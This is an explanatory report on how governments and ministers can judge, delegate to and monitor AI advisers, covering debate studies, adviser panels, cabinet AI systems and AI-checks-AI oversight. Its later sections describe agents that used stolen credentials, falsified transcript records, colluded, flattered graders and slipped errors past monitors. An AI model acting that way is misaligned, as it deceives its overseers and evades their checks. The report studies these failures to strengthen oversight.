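A minister's lack of skill is harder to fix than a lack of information, which the right report can supply. The minister could read every document about the grid and still not know whether an analysis is sound. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges that had the same information as the debaters. These judges were not consistently more accurate after a debate than when they answered the question directly, and debate could make a much weaker judge less accurate.

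*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total, in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each question had one true and one false answer. In the main experiment, each judge gave an answer, read one debate with three short turns per side, and then answered again.

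| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, lone adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Unfamiliar technologies, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Unfamiliar technologies, lone adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The judges' scores rose by 16 points, but only from below the 50% they would have got by guessing to a little above it. The debate and lone-adviser groups each had fewer than about 100 people, so the difference between their final scores could be due to chance. The questions also depended on facts, not on long chains of reasoning, so the results are weak evidence of how well a judge could follow a difficult engineering argument.

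Combining several people's verdicts improved accuracy more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further. The minister could easily copy this by having several officials read the same debate, write down separate verdicts and vote.

Debate helped AI judges less. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of a small open model from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate, after telling some of them to start from a false belief. On panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.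 These results are a reason not to have copies of the same AI adviser discuss a question until they agree.

Debate also seems to help less as the gap in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research comparing four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. Results from training are more encouraging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model that trained alone on mathematics problems soon learned to exploit a weaker AI judge's mistakes. When a critic argued against the model, the judge stayed reliable for longer. But unless the researchers constrained the critic, it too risked learning to fool the judge.

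#### What to compare debate with

Most of these studies compare debate to a lone adviser whose side the researchers chose at random. A real adviser would usually argue for what it believes, and a good one is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which simple forms of assistance made people no more accurate than freely consulting a modern model. Its researchers knew of no published test in which human judges using a leading model did better with any such method than with free consultation. Carro and colleagues did not compare debate to free consultation, because they also assigned their lone adviser a side.

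If the advisers are honest and well informed, a minister may do just as well by asking one of them as by having them debate. Debate is more valuable if any of them might be dishonest, because a dishonest adviser consulted alone would face no opposition.

### Chess with lying advisers

Chess provides a small-scale test of how well an unskilled person can judge advice. The player and the advisers all see the whole board, so a weak player lacks only the skill to judge the advice.

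Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) proposed such a test in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, which first appeared in September 2020. A player would receive advice from a chess program far stronger than either side. The program would be designed to make the player either win or lose, and the player would know only the odds of each. The designers would set those odds so that always following the advice was worse than always ignoring it. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, to show whether the advice changed that choice.

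The most useful result would be how low an adviser's chance of being friendly must fall before players ignore it. A threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%. Miller and colleagues explain that a friendly adviser might struggle because the best move often looks strange to a weaker player, and a deceptive adviser can say anything a friendly one can. A friendly adviser may therefore have to recommend moves that look good as well as being good. The proposal also includes a version in which friendly and deceptive advisers debate in front of the player.

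The paper describes a design and has no results, but Zane (2023) later organised a similar test with human advisers, which Yudkowsky had suggested, on the forum LessWrong. In each game of *Deception Chess*, a weaker player faced a computer opponent with advice from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make the weaker player lose.

The weaker player won the first game, in which the opponent made several mistakes. By rough estimates the opponent was about 400 rating points stronger, a gap that would normally leave the weaker player with about one point from ten games. But the player did not work out who was lying, and afterwards gave a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The liars had given mostly good advice in the first half of the game to gain trust. At one point the honest adviser recommended a bad move and a liar talked the player out of it.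 Later the player rejected a good sacrifice because it looked suspicious.

The second player was new to chess and lost. The player made the decisive mistake by capturing a rook on a liar's advice, while the honest adviser protested that it was a terrible blunder. Time was short, and the player could not follow arguments more than a move or two ahead, so the advisers had to talk about general principles, which the liars could do as convincingly as the honest one. A minister who can't follow the engineering would be in much the same position.

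Zane never organised a third game. One win in two is compatible with almost any underlying success rate, so the games are more useful as illustrations than as evidence. The first game illustrates that a good result doesn't prove the decision-maker could tell whom to trust.

### What people do with several AI opinions

A busy minister is more likely to read five short opinions than to judge a debate. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), Tsuchiya and Baba gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers. The participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether people on a speed date would want to meet again. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each prediction.

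Three advisers helped more than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Five advisers brought no clear improvement over one. When the five split three to two, reading their advice did not make people significantly more accurate on any task.

Tsuchiya and Baba also recorded what happened when a participant's first answer differed from that of the panel. Their figures for panels of three show how often the participant then switched to the panel's answer:

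| | All three agreed and were right | All three agreed and were wrong | Majority of two was right | Majority of two was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Speed dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

Participants gave in to a united panel much more often than to a divided one, but they followed wrong advice about as often as right advice. Disagreement among the advisers did not make participants noticeably better at telling when the panel was wrong. Each task had only about 30 participants, and the panel was rarely unanimous and wrong, so small differences in the table mean little. Participants also knew little about the people they were judging, whereas an engineer might know enough to spot a bad explanation.

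Participants' confidence rose when the advisers agreed and fell when they split two to one. This was partly reasonable, because the panels were right more often when they agreed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants saw what different parts of one AI system had concluded. The system was right 75% of the time whether or not the parts agreed, but participants were still more likely to follow it when the parts agreed. People can therefore treat agreement as evidence when it isn't, which is especially risky if the advisers share blind spots.

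#### Pressure from numbers

The number of advisers presenting an argument can also sway people. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five AI agents, using the same arguments each time. People felt more pressure from a group than from a single agent, and moved further towards the group's opinion. Five agents had no more effect than three, and more of the people who faced five moved away from the group's position.

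In a study by Lee and Lee (2026), *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, 127 people talked with three agents. On factual questions, people changed their minds fastest when all three opposed them, and slowest when one opposed them and two took their side. Some of that difference would be expected even from careful people, because those in the second case heard less opposition. More worryingly, when the agents changed sides one at a time, people's confidence kept rising until the end, as if each change were new evidence.

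Lee and Lee suggest telling users whether the agents draw on the same sources and having each agent explain why it changed its answer. A ministry could do both, and could also show the minister the advisers' reasons before revealing how many supported each answer.

#### A second opinion

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had participants use an AI model to help them decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. Some participants also saw a second opinion. In one experiment with 516 people, this opinion always came from a person, but it made little difference whether the researchers described it as another person's or another AI model's.

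Second opinions made people less likely to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong. In the first experiment, with 428 people, they took longer to decide but were not significantly more accurate. Tsuchiya and Baba's results show the same pattern, with a divided panel reducing the influence of both good and bad advice.

In a third experiment, Lu and colleagues let people choose when to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked followed bad advice less often without rejecting good advice more often, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the model. People who choose to ask may already be more careful, so the choice itself may not have caused the improvement. A ministry could still easily keep one adviser in reserve for cases where officials have doubts.

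### An experiment with real officials

Most of these participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on questions that did not affect them. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) comes closer to government by using an online game in which people play city managers. They make a forecast, receive advice from one or two sources and then revise their forecast. In one part, they have to enter a code within a time limit to get the second source's advice, so the researchers can see whether they make the effort. Unlike the players, real city managers have staff to consult and must answer to the public.

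A more decisive experiment would give officials real past cases, such as old applications to connect equipment to the grid, with the names changed and the outcomes hidden. The cases would be ones the AI advisers could not have learned about in training. The researchers would randomly divide the officials into four groups. One would decide without AI, one could freely question a single adviser, one would read five separate opinions and one would judge a debate. All the officials would have several days and could consult their own engineers.

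The researchers would instruct one or more advisers to defend the wrong answer in some cases, and all of them in others. Without such cases, officials could do well just by agreeing with the panel, and the experiment would not show whether they could recognise bad advice. Some cases should depend on a document that only the advisers have read, and others on an analysis that everyone can read but few can judge.

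Detecting an increase in correct decisions from 60% to 70% would take about 350 decisions in each group, or 35 officials with ten cases each. The study would need somewhat more than that, because one official's decisions tend to resemble each other. The researchers would record how often the officials followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice. If officials who judged a debate followed right advice more often and wrong advice less often than those with a single adviser, debate would be improving their judgment. If both rates fell, the officials would only be trusting the advisers less.

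## Does the decision stay with people?

If the grid panel picks the dangers to investigate, writes the options and drafts the approval, even a minister who is good at judging advice may have little to do but sign. Governments began giving AI systems formal roles near the top of the state in 2025, and they differ widely in how much they delegate.

### Five degrees of delegation

| Degree | What the panel does in the grid case | What the minister still does |
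|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Summarises the company's tests and the records of past blackouts | Works out the options and chooses one |
| Framing options | Proposes full connection, a trial in one region or refusal | Chooses one, or asks for others |
| Recommending | Advises a trial in one region | Accepts or rejects the advice |
| Deciding unless a person objects | Approves the trial on Friday unless the minister stops it | Has to notice a mistake in time |
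| Deciding | Approves the trial | Can only reverse it afterwards |

The biggest change comes between the third and fourth rows. If the panel only recommends connecting the company's model, the model stays disconnected when the minister does nothing, but if the panel's decision takes effect unless somebody objects, the model gets connected. A minister who receives 40 notices of such decisions a week and misses one in ten lets four take effect unread.

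Steps within one decision can also be delegated to different degrees. An ADGM Academy course for government teams in the United Arab Emirates teaches them to break a public service into steps and mark each one as suitable for automation, for a person with AI support or for a person alone. A ministry could do the same with the grid application, and might find that people still gave the final approval but that it had automated the choice of which risks to test.

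### The Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates

In April 2025 the Emirati government set up a Cabinet office to use AI to link the country's laws with court rulings and public services, according to the Dubai Media Office. Two months later the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an "advisory member" of the Cabinet from January 2026 and would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle* lists the system's tasks as supporting decisions, analysing them in real time and giving technical advice, and the prime minister did not mention a vote.

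On 2 September 2026 the UAE Cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, a system of 32 specialised advisers. According to the official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject that comes before the Cabinet, compare it with practice in other countries and with national priorities, and make recommendations based on an approved set of sources. The government did not say whether these 32 advisers are the advisory member it had promised for January or a separate system.

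On paper, the Cabinet has delegated only the task of making recommendations. But the system will also work with ministers around the clock to follow up decisions and their implementation. That could mean reminding a minister that a project is late, which an adviser can do, or sending instructions to a government agency, which would go beyond advice. The name does not make clear which is meant. *محمد بن راشد يوجه 3 رسائل رئيسية لفرق العمل* (2026), an Arabic article in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, calls the 32 "assistants", and the same Arabic word forms part of the government's term for agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks.

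#### A system for issuing decisions

At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a second system, for issuing Cabinet decisions. It operates within a governance framework, with support from agentic AI and the Cabinet AI Advisor. The government says its aims are continuity and speed.

That description fits very different arrangements. The AI might draft and circulate the text of decisions that ministers have already made, which would leave the decision with them. It might collect ministers' approvals between meetings and attach a recommendation to each request. Or it might issue a decision once a deadline passes without an objection, an arrangement that belongs in the fourth row of the table. The official account does not describe the steps or specify whether a named person must approve each decision before the system issues it. Nothing in it shows that any decision has gone out without a minister's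 approval.

Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) reports that the government's work on using AI in strategy and policy follows the principle "human leads, AI enables". The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) describes officials as keeping judgment over consequential matters but cites no rule. In Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026), members of a national programme for experts expect the Cabinet's advisers to support ministers without replacing them. One member, Sultan Al Raeesi, adds that AI's growing role in policy needs clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability. These aims are sensible, but a rule on sign-off would also have to specify who approves what and what happens if that person does nothing.

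The wider programme, however, would have AI carry out tasks and make decisions autonomously. In April 2026 the prime minister announced a two-year plan to convert half of the government's work to agentic AI. Under this plan, reported in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the technology. The following month the government put each minister in charge of the team that sets the ministry's adoption targets, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Ministers may therefore hesitate to reject AI advice, because doing so could look like slow adoption. Idowu and colleagues' advice to separate overseers from operators would apply here.

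The plan also covers systems that do work instead of giving advice. The government's first four AI agents handle procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, according to the Dubai Media Office. A procurement agent that compares bids would sit at the opposite end of the scale from one that awards contracts, so the whole government shouldn't be placed at one point on it.

#### What the 32 advisers may have in common

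The 32 advisers could be 32 different models or one model with 32 sets of instructions. The government did not name a supplier or a model when it launched them.

The UAE's other AI projects give only hints. In July 2026 The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government* (2026) reported that Inception42, a government-backed company, planned to start deploying agents across the federal government. It described the work as part of a collaboration between Inception42's parent company, G42, and Microsoft to create a unified AI platform. In November the Cabinet approved FedAI, which Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026) describes as a unified national infrastructure for developing and running agentic AI. FedAI's first 17 partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the Emirati company Arabic.AI, according to Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem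 as founding partner* (2026).

None of these reports establishes what systems the Cabinet's advisers run on. Seventeen partners could supply a varied panel. A common platform could also give the panel's members a shared document store, the kind of channel OpenAI's agents used in July.

The approved set of sources keeps unreliable material away from the advisers. But if all 32 use the same set, an omission affects them all, and whoever approves the sources has considerable influence over the advice.

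If each adviser specialises in one field, such as finance or the environment, ministers get only one opinion on each aspect of a proposal and have nothing to compare it with. If all 32 advisers instead judged every proposal, and their errors were as correlated as those Kohli measured on one set of questions, they would be equivalent to about 2.4 independent votes.

It is also unclear what ministers see when the advisers disagree. A new port might help the economy and damage the coast, so the economic and environmental advisers could both be right and still recommend different things. If another program merges their reports into one recommendation, ministers may not know there is a trade-off to weigh unless they also see the separate reports.

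#### Abu Dhabi's council

On 17 September 2026, The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reported on the first meeting that the council, part of the emirate's own government, held with an agentic AI platform. AI tools shaped the discussion, and the Crown Prince approved an expansion of the emirate's Liveability Strategy and a nurseries project. The formal decision therefore stayed with a named person, but a list of approvals does not show how much the tools changed it.

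### Albania and Britain

Albania made the boldest announcement, but its legal change was much smaller. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system, Diella, as a minister responsible for public procurement. It had started that year as an assistant on the government's online services portal. Rama promised that Diella would gradually take over decisions on tenders and make them free of corruption.

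That plan belongs in the last row of the table. However, the presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person remained answerable for whatever it did. Reuters (2025) noted in *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* that the government had given no details of human oversight. The title of minister is therefore little evidence of who decided a tender. To find out, an auditor would need the record of a particular contract, showing the system's ranking of the bids, any change an official made and the name of the person who signed.

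In 2025 Britain's government tested a more limited use of AI, a tool called Consult that sorts replies to public consultations. It tried the tool on more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Consult identified nearly the same themes as officials did. Officials still decide what to do about the replies, but the tool has some influence because it could put a rare but important objection under the wrong theme, where a busy official might never read it.

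### Whether officials follow AI advice

Formal powers set the limits of delegation, but within those limits much depends on how officials treat the advice they get. Researchers have tested for two possible problems. One is automation bias, in which people follow a computer's advice despite signs that it is wrong. The other is selective adherence, in which people follow the advice only when it fits what they already believe.

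*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) examined both in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' employment and were given a prediction of each teacher's performance. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants also saw information that contradicted the prediction.

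In the first experiment, 605 people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result. Its participants also followed a negative prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not last, because such alertness tends to fade.

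These results are evidence against the idea that officials defer to a machine simply because it is a machine. They don't show that officials defer the right amount, because people who trusted the algorithm and the expert equally could have trusted both too much. The experiments also used a single score, whereas a language model can give reasons and answer objections.

Working officials can also be selective about which advice they follow. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment, and explanations of the system's reasoning did not increase their trust. This could protect the public from bad advice when the officers' judgment is sound, but it also means that good advice will not easily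 correct an officer's prejudice.

More recent trials give less reason to trust human oversight. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025), about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI support. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Decisions made with either system would have met a rule that a person must review each recommendation.

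Training may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors worked through six cases and could consult a language model's advice. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. The study had no group without AI, so it compares flawed advice only with sound advice. The Emirati government, which plans to train 80,000 employees to use AI, would still need to check whether they notice its mistakes.

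Tsuchiya and Baba tested united and divided panels with members of the public. Nobody has yet repeated the test with a cabinet, whose members have staff, political interests and more at stake.

The two worries would affect a cabinet in different ways. A minister who sponsors a proposal already thinks it is good, and may accept a favourable assessment without much scrutiny but search an unfavourable one for faults. On a subject as unfamiliar as the grid model, the minister may have no prior view, and the greater danger is that they simply defer to the assessment.

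### Records that would show drift

Drift is a gradual move down the table of degrees that nobody formally decides to make. A government could detect it from records it already keeps or could easily start keeping.

| Record | Possible sign of drift | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations that people overrule | It falls year after year | The advice has improved |
| Overruled advice, divided into welcome and unwelcome | Officials reject only the unwelcome kind | The unwelcome advice is less accurate |
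| Time between receiving advice and deciding | Too short to read the report | Staff had already studied the question |
| Officials' own views, written down before they see the advice | Officials stop writing them, or always change them to match | Officials have learned that the advice is reliable |
| Decisions that no named person approved | They spread from routine matters to important ones | The government has changed its rules openly |
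| Deliberate errors that officials catch | They catch fewer each year | The errors have become harder to spot |

The overall rate at which ministers overrule advice can hide the problem that the Dutch studies identified. Suppose a cabinet receives 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable assessments in a year, and ten of each are wrong. Ministers overrule two of the favourable ones and 30 of the unfavourable ones. At least eight bad proposals then go through with the advisers' support, even though rejecting 16% of the advice looks like healthy independence.

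Officials should also time drafting and review separately. Gokulan (2026) reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that the strategy the Emirati government approved in November 2026 aims to cut the time needed for government operations and for developing strategies by at least half. Most of that saving could come from faster drafting, which would leave ministers as much time to think as before. A single figure for the whole process would not distinguish faster drafting from a cut in the time people spend checking the result.

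They also need figures from before the advisers arrived, because cabinets have always approved a great deal that ministers have not studied. At the meeting that launched the 32 advisers, the Emirati Cabinet also approved the negotiation and signing of 70 international agreements and memoranda. Ministers must have relied on their staff for most of those. The important change would be if staff passed on the panel's view instead of forming their own.

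Deliberate errors provide the clearest evidence of whether officials still catch bad advice, because the testers know the right answer. With a real recommendation, the government may wait years to learn whether accepting it was a mistake. An independent audit office could place 20 flawed recommendations a year among the real ones and withdraw them before anyone acted on them. If officials caught 16 in the first year and seven in the third, a fall that large would rarely happen by chance.

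Cabinet papers are usually secret, and the Emirati system is designed to keep the matters it handles confidential. A government could still publish yearly totals for each of these records without revealing any proposal. It could also publish the rule on sign-off, including what the system does when a minister does not reply.

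## Can AI systems be trusted to check other AI systems?

A government that keeps records of how its advisers behave also needs somebody to read them. Five advisers working on the power grid may write more in a week than the ministry's engineers could read in a year. If the minister approves the connection, the company's model will also send instructions to power stations day and night. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* raises the same problem for software, where AI models may one day write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. The obvious solution is to have another AI system do the reading.

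### The regress of checkers

Suppose the ministry buys a monitor that reads the advisers' reasoning and the model's instructions and reports anything suspicious. If the engineers can't check the advisers' work, they can't easily tell whether the monitor has checked it properly either. A second monitor could review the first, but then somebody has to review the second. Extra monitors, like extra advisers, help only if they miss different things.

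Monitors can let flaws through even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. Two of the models often refused to take part, but when a model refuses, people at least know that the work hasn't been done.

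Honest mistakes can be harder to notice. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that training will concentrate an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a monitor makes 100 mistakes a year, of which reviewers would notice 80. Its developers use the reviewers' corrections to train away 75 of those. The monitor now makes 25 mistakes a year, but reviewers would miss 20 of them. The ministry sees reported mistakes fall from 80 to five and may trust the monitor more than it should.

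Bowkis and colleagues add that people can combine correct findings into an overconfident conclusion. A monitor might correctly report that each of twelve substations can handle the new model, but nobody has tested what happens when all twelve respond to it at the same time.

### Where the regress can stop

The regress is not a problem when an answer is much easier to check than to find. If the monitor reports that the model will overload the northern line at 4 p.m. on a hot day, an engineer can run that one case to check. But if it reports no overloads, the engineer has no specific case to run. A ministry can therefore more safely rely on the monitor to find problems than to confirm that there are none.

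The ministry can plant errors to test how far to trust the monitor when it reports no problems. Suppose engineers hide 50 flaws in the company's safety documents, and the monitor finds 45 of them along with 18 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the monitor finds about 90% of both, so there were about 20 real flaws and it missed about two. If the planted flaws are easier to spot, it has probably missed more.

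Engineers can also check a random sample by hand. If 5% of the 10,000 records that the monitor passed as clean contain a problem, engineers who reread 300 of them will find about 15. But if only five of the 10,000 contain a problem, the engineers have a 14% chance of finding any. Sampling works well for common mistakes, while planted errors are better for rare dangers that people already know about. Neither is likely to reveal a rare danger that nobody has thought of.

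### The METR and Redwood investigation

The investigators who studied the July attack on Hugging Face had to delegate much of their checking. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, a person would need about 50 hours to read one and more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

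Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Some of these agents managed large groups of other agents, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages. The work used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators say they had to defer substantially to the agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

The investigators' agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless description. Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.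 The investigators had another agent review the case, but this made the account less accurate. The reviewer replied that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They also worried that reading so many transcripts of agents colluding might make the model more likely to collude.

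To guard against errors, they checked the agents' work by hand where they could and rewrote the agents' instructions when the results were poor. To find out whether any transcripts were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. They had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report.

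The records were less secure, since agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. AI agents conducted the search that produced this figure, and the investigators expect the true share to be somewhat higher because the search missed several cases they found by other means. Skilful alterations would also have been harder to find than the small tests they noticed.

The investigation's counts therefore deserve more confidence than its account of motives. In a summary, Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That finding came from an AI search of the transcripts and required the kind of judgment on which GPT-5.6 Sol had been too charitable. The investigators believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but no one could have done the work by hand in the time available.

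### AI judges favour models like themselves

The investigators' experience with one model fits a broader finding. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether AI judges mark models that resemble them too highly. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once with a list of possible answers and once without. Nine AI judges then marked the answers given without the list as right or wrong, using only their own knowledge.

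Goel and colleagues used the multiple-choice answers to measure how alike each judge and model were:

similarity = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a simplified version of the measure, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was.

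All nine AI judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves. Better models are also more like good judges, so Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's accuracy. Similarity and marks were still correlated, at 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

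A likely explanation is that a judge without an answer key accepts the mistakes it would make itself. If the adviser and the monitor have both wrongly learned that a cut-off switch acts instantly, the monitor will approve a safety case that depends on this. Choosing a monitor from another company may not be enough, because Goel and colleagues found the same bias across model families. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The models Goel and colleagues tested are now old, so the ministry should measure how often its own systems make the same mistakes.

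An adviser can also learn which answers score well with a particular judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If the ministry rewards its advisers for passing the monitor's checks, it should expect them to get better at passing those checks whether or not their advice improves.

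### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

AI systems can also fail to check work even when they are able to. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. They repeated most tests about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27. The average cost would then be at least

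(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between lives and money. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A ministry therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

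Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing sick patients, or to fix the problem once they had noticed it. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was about 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. When the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to about four points. The explanation worked less well for the news task. It also relies on an AI model's reading of the runs. That model came from the same Claude family and knew how each run had ended, though the researchers required it to support every finding with a quotation.

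Several familiar safeguards did not reliably help. Teams of agents did worse than a single agent even when they reviewed one another's work, sometimes with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety didn't solve the problem either. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

Two measures worked best together. The manager named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and wrote a document setting out what safety required. On the sepsis task, appointing the lead alone raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points, the document alone by 15, and both together by 32. Even with both measures, one model fell eight points short of a single agent on the news task.

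The study covers only Claude models, and its tasks forced a choice between safety and another goal. A team might do better when it can achieve both. The remedy also conflicts with the limits on an adviser, because a safety lead that can change anything does more than advise. In the grid case, the ministry could make an engineer the safety lead and use AI critics to help. Without a safety lead, five critics might each examine one part of the model and assume that another had tested the whole.

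### Research that AI agents can score

Delegation has worked better where researchers could score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten unwanted behaviors out of small open models. These behaviors included deception, revealing private information and agreeing with users who were wrong. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods and sharing the results.

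Each method's score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

share achieved = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 achieved half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the results across tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if a method makes no improvement on even one test. An agent therefore could not succeed by raising scores on the easy tests and ignoring a hard one.

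The best method for each habit also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A ministry that judges a monitor by one number could likewise get a monitor that is good at little else.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the habits. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

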